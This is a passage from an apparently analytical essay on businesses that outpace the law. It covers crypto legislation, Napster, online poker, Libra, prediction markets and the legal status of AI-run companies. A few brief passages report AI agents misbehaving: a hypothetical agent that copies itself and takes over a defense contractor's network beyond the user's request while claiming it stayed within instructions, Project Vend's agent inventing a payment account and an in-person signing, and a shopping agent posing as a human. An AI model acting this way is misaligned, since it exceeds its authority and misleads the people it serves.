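The industry therefore wants a law that settles which agency regulates what. The House passed such a bill, the *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025* (CLARITY Act), by 294 to 134 on July 17, 2025. It would divide the market between the SEC and the CFTC and create new legal categories for exchanges, brokers and dealers in digital commodities. Exchanges would have to register and keep customers' assets separate from their own.

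The Senate was slower. In January 2026 Coinbase withdrew its support for a Senate draft, partly because it limited the rewards Coinbase pays customers who hold stablecoins, and the Banking Committee postponed its vote. Banks wanted those limits because they feared losing deposits. Just before the floor vote, PYMNTS's *Senate Clarity Act Vote Tees Up Crypto Collision With Traditional Finance* (2026) reported that the remaining fights were mainly about the industry's involvement with banks.

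The president's own crypto interests were the other obstacle. The bill needed 60 votes to go forward, so it needed Democrats, many of whom wanted ethics rules first. Crypto in America's *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* (2026) describes a proposal by Gallego and a Republican, Thom Tillis, that would have barred federal elected officials from issuing tokens and made them sell related investments or put them in a blind trust. The White House had not replied to it by September 10. Five days later the motion to take up the bill failed, 49 to 50. The industry had spent about $10 million to help elect Gallego, but he still attached a condition that the White House would not accept.

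*Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón 2026) reported that crypto committees spent over $170 million of a roughly $260 million fund on the 2026 midterms. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $75 million to support Republicans, $30 million to support Democrats and $36 million to oppose Democrats. The biggest target was again Brown, who was running for Ohio's other Senate seat. The industry spent $64 million on that race, and he won. Bryan Steil, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost his seat in Wisconsin.

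Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92 percent. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost. It did better in primaries, and in Nebraska it helped a friendly member of the Senate Banking Committee keep their seat.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Daodu (2026) reports in *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?* that the act lapses if it is still pending when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, and that no new Senate vote was scheduled in early November. Senator Cynthia Lummis was still arguing for it in mid-November, according to *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026). The industry will probably have to start again with a less friendly Congress.

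### Did the money change the law?

The presidential election explains the SEC's reversal on crypto better than Fairshake's spending does, although Fairshake's leaders and some of its critics would like people to credit the spending. Presidents choose who leads the SEC, and Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race. Still, it is hard to separate the election completely from the industry's money. Trump had called bitcoin a scam in 2021 and became its champion in 2024, while crypto executives were donating to his campaign. The public facts don't show whether they bought his support or he saw voters and a business opportunity.

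A court defeat explains one important change in SEC policy, which came before the election. In August 2023 an appeals court ruled that the SEC had no good reason to reject a fund that held bitcoin when it had approved funds based on bitcoin futures. The agency approved the first funds holding bitcoin in January 2024, under Gensler. In July 2023 a judge had also ruled that Ripple's sales of its token on exchanges were not securities sales, but another judge in the same court rejected that reasoning within weeks. The SEC had won several cases against token issuers, and it was far from losing to Coinbase when it dropped that case.

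Established financial firms both helped and opposed the exchanges. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, applied to offer a bitcoin fund in June 2023, which made the product look respectable, and Coinbase holds the bitcoin for most such funds. The funds also gave exchanges some protection against a ban. When FTX failed in 2022, its customers suffered but the banking system was barely affected. After 2024, a ban would have hit ordinary brokerage accounts. But the banks that welcomed crypto as a product fought Coinbase when it competed for their deposits.

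Money probably mattered most in Congress, where the industry needed Democrats. In May 2024, two months after Porter's defeat, 71 House Democrats voted for an earlier market-structure bill that the Biden administration opposed. Some surely agreed with the bill on its merits, while others may have feared that Fairshake would spend against them as it had against Porter. The second explanation is weaker because nobody knows whether Fairshake's money decided her race, or Brown's in Ohio later that year. Brown lost by less than 4 points in a state that Trump won by 11, so he may have lost because it was a bad year for Democrats there.

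The failed Senate vote is the best evidence that money alone does not secure legislation. It took place before the midterms, when Fairshake's reputation was intact and it still had plenty to spend. But the industry had tied itself to a president who then went into the crypto business himself, which gave Democrats a reason to refuse their support that advertising did not remove.

### Licensing in the European Union

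European exchanges won acceptance with much less conflict. The European Commission proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) in 2020, a year after Facebook's plan for a private currency called Libra had alarmed governments. The EU adopted MiCA in 2023. It made the American argument over whether tokens are securities less important, because an exchange needs permission either way. Tokens that qualify as financial instruments stay under existing securities law, and MiCA covers most of the others.

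To get a MiCA license, an exchange must have a registered office in a member state, real management in the EU and at least one director who lives there. It must hold minimum capital, keep customers' tokens apart from its own and compensate customers for losses that are its fault. Binance could not have met these conditions while it had no headquarters, and FTX's loans to Alameda would have broken them.

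The EU's rules for exchanges took effect on December 30, 2024, and member countries could give existing firms until July 1, 2026, to get a license. Coinbase got one from Luxembourg in June 2025, which lets it serve the whole EU. Exchanges had lobbied over the details, and in 2022 the industry helped defeat wording that might have banned bitcoin. But because officials had written rules that fit exchanges, firms could apply for a license without having to elect anyone or overturn a regulator's reading of an old case.

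Since a MiCA license from one country is valid across the EU, firms can choose which country grants it, much as American companies choose to incorporate in Delaware. In July 2025 the EU's securities authority criticized Malta's regulator for not examining one applicant thoroughly enough. MiCA also leaves out fully decentralized services, which run without any intermediary, because there would be no company to hold the license.

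## Cases that failed or remain undecided: Napster, online poker, Libra and prediction markets

Uber, Airbnb and Coinbase are well known because they succeeded, at least for a while, so they cannot show how often firms that try to change the law succeed. That would require a list of every firm that tried, including those that closed after one letter from a regulator, and no such list exists. People forget even a legal success if the firm does not last. Sidecar won the same legal category in California as Uber and Lyft, but it could not match their spending and closed at the end of 2015.

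Famous failures cannot supply the missing rate either, since a firm has to get quite big before anyone notices that it failed. They are more useful for checking explanations. If every successful firm had a large following, that means little unless the failures had smaller ones, and some of them did not. (FTX is no help here, because fraud brought it down and not the law on exchanges.)

### Napster

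In June 1999 the college student Shawn Fanning released Napster, a program for finding songs on other people's computers and copying them for free. The company's machines kept an index of who had which file, but the music never passed through them. Use peaked in February 2001, at about 26 million people. Napster met most of the business conditions on Pollman and Barry's list, since it could add users at almost no cost, was in constant touch with them, and had investors willing to wait for profits. Yet they mention it only for its bankruptcy, as an example of what a firm risks when its business depends on an unsettled legal question.

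Napster's opponents were unusually well organized. Five groups sold most of the world's recorded music, and in December 1999 their record companies sued Napster together. Copyright law let them sue directly, without persuading any official to act, and ask for up to $150,000 for each work that someone had deliberately copied.

On July 26, 2000, less than eight months after record companies sued Napster, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered it to stop helping users trade copyrighted music. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold, but upheld most of it the following February in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001). Napster had relied on the 1984 video recorder case, in which the Supreme Court refused to hold a manufacturer liable for what its customers taped. The appeals judges found Napster's case different because it knew about particular illegal files and could block them through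 its index, and as many as 87 percent of the files may have been under copyright.

The record companies then had to list the songs they owned, and Napster had to block them. Its filters missed some, so in July 2001 the trial judge ordered the service to stay offline until the filters caught them all. *A&M Records v. Napster* (Beezer, 2002) upheld that order on appeal, but by then Napster had been offline for almost nine months. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2002.

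Napster did try to change the law. In April 2001 its chief executive asked a Senate committee to require record companies to license songs online for a fixed fee, and the company urged its users to write to Congress. Congress had no reason to act quickly, and Napster was offline within three months.

Later services such as Grokster got rid of the central index, so no company could see or block what users shared. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the makers of such software were still liable if they had encouraged people to copy illegally. Downloading music instead became respectable through services that complied with copyright law. Apple opened its online music store in 2003 with licenses from all five major record companies.

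### Online poker

Millions of Americans played poker for money on foreign websites in the early 2000s. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which legislators attached to a port security bill in October 2006, made it a crime for a gambling business to accept payment for unlawful online bets, but set no penalty for players. It also required federal regulators to make banks and card networks block such payments. Whether poker was unlawful still depended on older federal and state laws.

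PartyGaming, the largest poker company, was listed in London. It left the United States at once and lost more than half its market value in a day. The privately owned PokerStars, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker stayed, arguing that poker was a game of skill. They were operating in a legal gray area, as Uber later did, but they still had to move money through American banks. According to prosecutors, they disguised players' deposits as payments to fake online shops for things like jewelry and golf balls. When banks noticed, the payment processors bought into a struggling Utah bank that agreed to handle the deposits.

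On April 15, 2011, federal prosecutors in New York charged 11 people, including the founders of all three companies. The prosecutors also seized the sites' web addresses and sued for at least $3 billion. Full Tilt turned out to owe its players about $390 million but had only about $60 million in the bank. PokerStars settled in 2012 for $731 million, without admitting wrongdoing, and part of that money was used to repay Full Tilt's customers.

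The players had organized by then. The Poker Players Alliance claimed more than a million members, and its chairman was a former senator, Alfonse D'Amato. In July 2010 a House committee voted 41 to 22 for a bill to license online gambling, but the bill never reached the floor. The players' support did not solve the payments problem. Banks had little to gain from poker and risked criminal charges. Even players who did not care about the law could not play if their banks refused the payments.

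Online poker came back under license. In December 2011 the Justice Department announced that an important federal gambling law covered only sports betting, and Nevada, Delaware and New Jersey had legal sites by the end of 2013. PokerStars got a New Jersey license in 2015, after new owners bought it.

### Libra

Facebook announced Libra on June 18, 2019, with 27 partners that included Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Uber. Libra was a planned digital currency, backed by a mix of national currencies, that people would be able to send each other through Facebook's apps starting in 2020. Facebook had about 2.4 billion monthly users, but nobody was using Libra yet, so a ban would not have taken a service away from anyone.

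Officials objected the same day. France's finance minister said Libra must not become a rival to national currencies, and the chair of the House Financial Services Committee asked Facebook to stop work on it. In July the head of the Federal Reserve told Congress he had serious concerns. In October two senators wrote to Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Stripe, warning that regulators would look harder at all their payment business if they joined. PayPal had already left, and the other three followed within days. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, then promised Congress that Libra would not launch anywhere until American regulators approved it.

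Libra's backers spent the next two years trying to satisfy regulators. They replaced the mixed currency with tokens tied to single currencies, applied for a Swiss license, renamed the project Diem, and moved it to the United States. In January 2022 they sold its assets for about $200 million, having never issued a coin. Diem's chief executive said it had become clear from talks with federal regulators that the project could not go ahead.

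Tether, a company that issues a dollar stablecoin, had asked for much less permission. By the time Diem closed, Tether had paid regulators about $60 million in penalties and had nearly $80 billion of its tokens in circulation. This is decent evidence that it helps to grow before asking permission. But Facebook was also far more alarming than Tether, because it could have offered a new currency to nearly a third of the world's population overnight. Officials had also just fined it $5 billion over its handling of personal data. They might have been more patient with a company they trusted.

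### 23andMe and its rivals

Studying a whole group of early firms, including the ones that gave up, is a better way to deal with selection bias. *Shaping Nascent Industries* (Gao and McDonald, 2022) does this for personal genomics, the business of selling DNA tests directly to the public. It compares five pioneering ventures, using interviews and documents to trace how each dealt with regulators who did not yet understand the technology. In their account, a venture's product decisions are also a way of dealing with its regulator.

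23andMe launched in 2007 with money from Google and the drug company Genentech. Its best-known rivals were Navigenics and the Icelandic company deCODE. All three sold reports on customers' risk of disease, and nobody had settled whether such a report was information or a medical device. In June 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the three companies that their reports were medical devices and needed its approval. Larger companies bought Navigenics and deCODE in 2012, and both soon stopped selling to consumers.

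23andMe applied to the FDA for clearance of its genetic test in 2012, then failed to answer the agency for six months while it prepared a television campaign. On November 22, 2013, the FDA told it to stop selling the test. 23andMe had almost half a million customers but did not organize them against the agency or go to court. It stopped giving new customers health reports and kept selling them ancestry reports, which the FDA had not objected to. This allowed the business to survive while it ran the studies the FDA wanted, including tests of whether ordinary people understood the reports. The agency authorized a test for carriers of Bloom syndrome, a rare disease, in February 2015, and reports on the risk of ten conditions, including Parkinson's and Alzheimer's, in April 2017.

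In these decisions, the FDA also changed the rules by creating new categories that other companies could use. 23andMe won the decisions by satisfying the regulator, so its method was closer to conforming than to what Uber did. It also had richer backers than most of its rivals, and a comparison of five firms cannot separate the effect of money from that of strategy. Even with regulatory approval, 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, after a large data breach and years of losses.

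### Prediction markets

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a dollar if some event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies a 60 percent chance. The two biggest companies are Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi's founders, Tarek Mansour and Luana Lopes Lara, spent about two years getting a license from the CFTC before opening, and received it in 2020. Polymarket, which took payment in cryptocurrency, opened that year without one. It paid a $1.4 million penalty in 2022 and agreed to block Americans, then bought a licensed exchange in 2025 to return to the US market.

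In 2023 the CFTC barred Kalshi from offering contracts on which party would control Congress because it considered them gaming. Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 a federal judge ruled that the agency had defined gaming too broadly. An appeals court let trading start in October. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, puts trading on the 2024 elections at $8.5 billion across the two sites, nearly all of it on the presidential race. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025, after Trump had taken office.

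By then Kalshi had moved into sports. Since January 2025 it has let people nationwide trade on who will win a game, without getting the state licenses or paying the state taxes required of sportsbooks. It argues that its contracts are swaps, financial contracts that only the CFTC can regulate under federal law. If that is right, federal law preempts state gambling law, much as state law preempted city taxi rules for Uber. Nevada and New Jersey ordered Kalshi to stop in March 2025, Kalshi sued them, and many other states have since joined the dispute.

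Sports made Kalshi very large. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) puts its trading volume at about $142 billion for the third quarter of 2026. About $68 billion of that came from parlays, which pay only if several things all happen. *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports about $14.8 billion in trading on Polymarket's American site in October. Trading on the 2026 elections totaled only $2.7 billion across the two companies' sites. Volume overstates the money at risk if it counts a five-cent contract as a full dollar, and the overstatement is largest for parlays because most of them are long shots.

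Kalshi also won the support of the CFTC, which had previously opposed it. By June 2026 the agency had sued nine states to stop them from regulating prediction markets, according to CBS News' *Some states want to regulate prediction markets. Should the feds let them?* Donald Trump Jr. advises both Kalshi and Polymarket.

Prediction markets have done less well in court. In April 2026 the federal appeals court covering New Jersey sided with Kalshi. On November 17 another appeals court ruled 2 to 1 that Maryland could enforce its gambling law, and Raymond (2026), in *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*, notes that two more had already ruled against the company. Gouker (2026), in *Kalshi, Utah, And The Consequences Of Playing Chicken With States*, cites a gambling lawyer's count of 44 wins for states and tribes and 6 for the exchanges. The count covers contested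 rulings, mostly early ones, on injunctions and similar requests, so it can't be used to predict how the Supreme Court would rule.

Utah, which allows no gambling, went further and filed 14 criminal charges, 13 of them felonies, against Kalshi and its two founders on October 28. The CFTC had sued the state the day before, but the case continued, and a court ordered the founders to appear in person on December 4. Kalshi announced on November 23 that it was pausing business in Utah, and the state moved to drop the charges the next day, as The Salt Lake Tribune's *After Kalshi pulls out of Utah, state moves to drop criminal charges* (2026) reports. Prosecutors got Kalshi out of the state in less than four weeks, after a year and a half of civil lawsuits elsewhere had mostly failed to slow its growth.

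The industry has since become more conciliatory toward the states. It used to say that 50 sets of rules would be unworkable, but in November its trade group endorsed a New York bill that would require age checks and give the state 10 percent of the fees that exchanges earn there. Gouker (2026), in *Can Prediction Markets Thread The Needle On State Taxation And Regulation?*, interprets the endorsement as a backup plan in case the Supreme Court rules against the exchanges. He doubts New York will pass the bill, because the state's licensed sportsbooks pay a 51 percent tax and some might become prediction markets to avoid it.

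The main question is still open in December 2026. New Jersey asked the Supreme Court in September to hear its case. Tupikova (2026), in *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, describes the unusual group that supported the request, including a Native American tribe with a stake in the casino business. Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, counted three such petitions in early November and expects the Court to take up the issue, perhaps this term. If Kalshi wins, it will have created legal sports betting in every state without winning a vote in any legislature. Otherwise, it will need permission from states it has spent two years fighting.

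### How opponents got around the users

Napster and the poker sites lost despite having millions of users, because the people who stopped them did not need those users' votes. The record companies could enforce a legal right in court, as German taxi companies did when they won a ban on Uber's unlicensed drivers. American taxi owners, however, mostly had to ask city officials for help, and Uber's riders could pressure those officials.

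A firm probably finds it harder to escape control of payments than a lawsuit, because it can move its computers abroad but still has to collect money from its customers. Cryptocurrency has weakened this control but not removed it. Many Americans seem to have kept trading on Polymarket's foreign site after 2022 by hiding their locations, and the CFTC has reportedly reopened an investigation into this. Polymarket still chose to buy a license, because most Americans would rather pay from a bank account.

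Early action by officials is the least certain of the three obstacles. It stopped Libra, which had to be announced in advance because it needed Visa and Mastercard as partners. A firm that needs no partners can grow without telling anyone, and officials may not learn of it until banning it has become difficult.

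## AI-run businesses under existing law

Existing US law already allows an AI agent to run an online shop. The shop can be an ordinary LLC whose owner lets the agent choose the stock and set the prices, and a customer with a complaint can sue the company. The law is unclear when no person controls the company any longer because its owner has died, abandoned it or given up all power over it. Most of the AI-run businesses that people have tried in public avoid this problem because people or ordinary companies own them, pay for them and sign their documents.

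### When the firm has an owner

An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own property or be a party to a contract. American lawyers generally regard it as a "mere instrumentality", or tool, of whoever uses it, according to training slides from the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The legal status of the agent that runs the bicycle parts shop is therefore closer to that of equipment, such as a vending machine, than to that of a manager.

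Contracts the AI agent makes can still bind the shop. According to Baker McKenzie, another law firm, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers programs that act without human review. A court cannot reject a contract just because such a program made it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person or company the contract would bind. Judges still have to decide when attribution is fair, which would matter if an agent went far beyond its instructions.

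Blaming the software has not worked well so far. Air Canada's website chatbot gave a grieving customer the wrong advice about a discount fare, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite the case but argue that responsibility is much harder to attribute once agents from several organizations work together.

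*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a man taps "Yes" when an agent offers to speed up his internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because his router has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest report that they stayed within his instructions. Many people could be held responsible, but the law has no easy way to determine which of them should be.

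An AI-run firm also needs other companies to give it access to their sites. Baker McKenzie describes a large online marketplace's suit against the developer of an AI shopping agent that allegedly posed as a human visitor when it entered customers' accounts. A judge ordered the agent off the site, even though the customers had agreed to let it use their accounts. The order is on hold during an appeal.

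### Bayern's company with no members

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern made the best-known argument that software could run a company with no owner. He proposed doing this in four steps.

1. Someone forms an LLC and is its only member, as an LLC's owners are called.
2. That person adopts an operating agreement (the contract that governs an LLC's internal affairs) under which the company does whatever a certain program decides.
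3. The person transfers money and other property to the company.
4. The person resigns, and nobody takes their place.

The second step resembles existing agreements that depend on outside events, such as a lease whose rent follows a price index. Courts enforce these agreements, and an operating agreement could depend on a program's output in the same way. The LLC is already a legal person, so the program can determine what it does without becoming one.

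The fourth step is more doubtful. Under the model statute that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. In answer to states that insist on a member, Bayern (2019) asks whether a company with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously, and so in practice never act. One state that allowed LLCs without members would be enough, because American courts generally judge a company's internal arrangements by the law of the place that chartered it.

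The same kind of argument won in *Salomon*, where it was enough that the bootmaker had met the wording of the statute. But Bayern's founder would not be there, as Salomon was, to be questioned about the business.

### LoPucki's warning, and the objections

The law professor Lynn LoPucki thought Bayern was right about the law and found this alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) uses the title term for legal entities that no human controls, and expects them to do best in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over human-controlled entities is greatest. The threat of prison cannot deter a program, and a legal identity would let it hide that it is a program while it traded and built up wealth.

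LoPucki doubts that a ban would work. Governments, especially in the United States, often do not know who controls the companies they charter, so they could not tell which ones to shut down. A company can also re-register in another jurisdiction, and jurisdictions compete for the fees. Benedict (2025), in *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, similarly worries that regulators assume they can identify a decision-maker within their own borders and compel that person to obey.

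LoPucki overstated the case in a newspaper article the same year when he wrote that legal scholars agreed that anyone could lawfully put an algorithm in control of a corporation. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, as Arbel and colleagues note, so a Delaware corporation would need at least a figurehead. The lawyer Matthew Scherer also rejected Bayern's reading of the LLC statutes. Legislatures wrote those laws to let people organize their businesses flexibly, and a judge reading them for that purpose could refuse to let a technicality produce an ownerless company. Delaware's LLC law also provides for dissolution when no members remain, though the LLC's agreement can change how long the company has to find a new one.

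No court seems to have ruled on a memberless LLC run by software, so each side is predicting what judges would do. Scherer's prediction seems more likely to be right when a company has hurt someone and nobody can be held responsible, because judges already look past a company's legal form when people have used it for fraud or injustice. Bayern's point about powerless members is harder to answer, because a company with a member on paper breaks no obvious rule, and a judge would have little reason to examine it until it failed to pay a debt.

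### Shops run by AI agents

The best-documented experiment is Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. For about a month in spring 2025, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent could search the web, email suppliers, set prices and chat with customers, and Andon Labs' staff stocked the shelves. The agent began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. It sold tungsten cubes at a loss, gave discounts to nearly everyone who asked, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at the family's home address from the TV show The Simpsons.

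Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. With newer models, better record-keeping tools and a second agent as chief executive, the business expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped losing money. The agents still made legal mistakes. One was ready to agree to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures. The same agent also offered someone a security job at less than California's minimum wage. At *The Wall Street Journal*, which tested a similar machine, reporters used forged board documents to get free goods, and the machine lost over $1,000.

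In 2026 Andon Labs used AI agents to run shops open to the public. In San Francisco it took a three-year lease on a store and let an agent called Luna choose the goods and hire the staff. In Stockholm an agent called Mona ran a café, which took in about $5,700 in its first few weeks and spent most of its roughly $21,000 budget, partly on thousands of napkins and rubber gloves.

These results are weak evidence of whether AI can run a business profitably now, because the models of late 2026 are much more capable. The legal arrangements are more informative. Andon Labs, an ordinary company, supplied the money and formally employs Luna's staff, so a worker with a complaint knows whom to sue. Nearly all the customers of the earlier office shop were Anthropic employees, who could put up with mistakes that members of the public might have sued over.

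### Who signed for Manfred

On May 1, 2026, ClawBank, a small financial software project in Kent, Ohio, announced on X that its AI agent Manfred had formed a company. According to JBizNews, ClawBank cited an Ohio registration for Aineko LLC and said the agent had acted without direct instructions. Manfred had also obtained a federal tax number and a bank account. ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, calls this a "zero-human company".

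Later accounts disagree about who signed the founding documents. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), from a company that sells blockchain services, reports that no human did, but then explains why tax and banking rules make this hard to believe. Claw Times (2026) describes Manfred as exploiting a legal gap that is open only if a human co-signs the initial filing. The blog post *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* names Conder as the company's legal guarantor but gives no source, and ends with an advertisement claiming that no human signature was required.

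The official rules are better evidence than any of these. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021), "one or more persons" must sign an LLC's founding document, which also needs the signed acceptance of an agent who will receive legal papers. The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) require a private company applying for a tax number to name a natural person who owns or controls it. Banks must also check identities. Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC* describes a service that lets AI agents open accounts, but the human owner still has to enter a Social Security number, photograph a driver's license and take a selfie.

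Either a person was responsible for these filings or some of them were false. If so, that person was most likely Conder, perhaps acting through his company, Fraction Software. Manfred may well have filled in the forms by itself, but that would not make it the company's legal founder.

It is harder to establish who owns Aineko and who paid for it. Ohio does not require LLCs to disclose their owners publicly, according to a 2015 note on LexBlog. BlockEden.xyz expected a federal law on reporting owners to cause trouble for ClawBank, but the Treasury had already exempted companies formed in the United States in March 2025. ClawBank did not make clear in its announcement whose money went into the account. Information about Aineko is therefore limited for the same reasons as for any other LLC whose owner prefers privacy.

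In June, two ClawBank agents, each with its own Ohio company, signed a contract for a logo. Payment was to go through automatically once the buyer accepted the work, according to *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents*. Because ClawBank's agents were on both sides, the deal is a weak test of whether strangers would do business with such a company.

### Laws against AI personhood

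Some states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, though no AI system has yet obtained it. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list that includes plants, bodies of water and objects in space. These laws, which cover AI as one item among many, were partly a response to campaigns for the legal rights of rivers and lakes.

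Idaho's and Utah's laws denying personhood to AI probably would not stop Bayern's company, because in his scheme the legal person is the LLC, and both states still recognize LLCs. AI agents can also act without being legal persons. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, calls them de facto subjects of law because what they do will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their status.

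Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, addresses the problem more directly. It would prohibit AI from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager, and would make people responsible for the harm AI causes. The bill had not passed when ClawBank registered Aineko in Ohio. Even if it passes, an owner could appoint a human manager who approves everything the agent proposes without reading it. A Delaware proposal would do the opposite and create a type of company, the AIC, that an AI agent would formally manage (Fortune, 2026).

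Under a California rule in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI acted autonomously. Baker McKenzie notes that a company can still argue that its AI did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

Suppose the AI-run shop sells its bad brake cables in California. The injured cyclist can sue the LLC, which cannot avoid liability by blaming the agent. But the rule leaves limited liability in place, so if the company has only $300 in the bank, the cyclist may have to show that the owner or the agent's developer was personally at fault to collect more. If the owner disappeared years ago, there may be nobody left to raise a defense. California does not require anyone to stay responsible for an AI-run firm or to insure it.

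### How large these firms are

Uber and DraftKings had hundreds of thousands of customers in a single city or state when officials tried to restrict them. The AI-run firms with public results are much smaller. They are office shops, a store, a café and a company whose best-known contract was for a logo. In another Anthropic experiment, Project Deal, AI agents traded on behalf of 69 employees and made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total.

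Payments between software agents are growing faster. Coinbase's system for them, x402, handled about 75 million transactions in 30 days in May 2026, but these were worth only $24 million in total, or about 32 cents each. That total doesn't measure the revenue of AI-run firms either, because an agent that pays for data or computing time is often working for an ordinary business. Some much larger companies now leave most of their routine work to AI, but people still make the main decisions, and customers would not think they were dealing with a new kind of firm.

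There are probably more AI-run firms than publicly known cases. State registries do not record whether software manages a company, and an owner who has handed everything over to an AI agent has no duty to disclose it. This makes these firms hard to ban, and their customers may not know they are dealing with one.

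## Two proposals to give AI-run companies a legal form: Delaware and Argentina

In 2026 two governments proposed new kinds of company for AI agents to run. Delaware's proposal, a draft that nobody had introduced in the legislature by mid-November, would set up a 30-month trial. Each company would need an owner, a minimum amount of cash and a committee's permission. In Argentina, President Javier Milei's government sent a bill to Congress in May, and in August, after critics objected, his allies promised to change it. The bill would permanently replace the country's general company law, and its original version allowed companies with no shareholders.

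### An AI agent as manager

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated June 2, has two parts. One sets up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised, temporary program that exempts selected firms from some rules so they can test a new activity. The other is a complete statute for a new kind of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC).

The manager of an AIC must be an AI agent. The draft defines an agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and pursues "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. The agent runs the business, acts on the company's behalf and must keep a signed record of each action, for which an electronic signature is enough. If the company loses its agent, the owner must run the business until a new one is appointed. If the company still has no agent after 30 days, a court can dissolve it. People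 can therefore manage an AIC only temporarily, whereas a Delaware corporation must have human directors.

Each AIC has exactly one owner, called its member. If the member dies, dissolves or goes bankrupt and nobody takes over, the AIC must close, and its operating agreement cannot override this rule. That excludes Bayern's company with no members, which depended on overriding a similar rule. One AIC cannot own another. The draft does not address the case where an AIC owns an ordinary LLC and that LLC applies to own a second AIC, though the committee could reject the application.

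The company statute would let an individual own an AIC, but the sandbox admits only entities organized under Delaware law, and its definition of "entity" excludes individuals. During the trial, every AIC would therefore belong to another company or a similar body, which would be named in the AIC's public certificate of formation. If that owner is an LLC, an outsider may learn nothing more, because Delaware does not publish the names of an LLC's owners. State officials would know more, since applicants must name a human contact and disclose the criminal convictions, lawsuits and regulatory penalties of their key personnel.

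Other rules would make an AIC easier to recognize and to sue. Its name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or "AIC", just as British companies had to add "Limited". It needs a registered agent in Delaware to accept legal papers. That agent must represent more than 50 companies that are not AICs and keep a staffed office open during business hours, so a mailbox would not be enough. The agent must also have contact details for a human representative of the owner and instructions for notifying the AI agent.

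An AIC can carry on any lawful business except banking. Its founder must describe the business in reasonable detail, and the company has no power to do anything outside that description. Early charters had similar limits, which is why Lord Onslow's promoters got into trouble for insuring ships under the charters of mining companies.

### The owner's liability

The principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz of the Wilmington law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, that companies would enter the sandbox to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. He compared the shield to any LLC's, but the draft would protect owners a little more. Courts sometimes make an owner pay a company's debts because the company was merely the owner's instrument or acted as the owner's agent. Under the draft, neither reason would be enough to make the owner pay if the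 AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time of the act in question.

To meet that standard, an AIC must be able to stay in business, pay its debts on time, and have enough capital for its kind of business. Its total assets must exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets. It must also hold at least that amount in cash or very safe short-term securities. The draft does not specify the minimum, so nobody can yet tell how much protection it would provide. If the Secretary chose $10,000, a serious injury claim could easily use it up.

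Some owners would lose their protection from liability even if the AIC had enough money. An owner would be liable for using the company to commit fraud or willfully break the law, or for letting it do business that the owner knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. "Willful" here also covers someone who should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. Owners would also remain liable under other laws for their own conduct. An owner who read a dozen complaints about snapped brake cables and did nothing might still have to pay.

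Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the shield looked too generous and that its backers had not justified it well enough, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Whether it is too generous depends partly on a conflict in the text.

Suppose the Secretary sets the minimum at $100,000, and the AI-run bicycle parts shop has $150,000 in cash and owes $30,000. It passes the financial tests, since its assets exceed its debts by $120,000. Its cables then injure several people, whose claims come to $2 million. The shop had enough capital when it sold the cables, so the injured people cannot hold the owner liable by arguing that the shop was only the owner's instrument.

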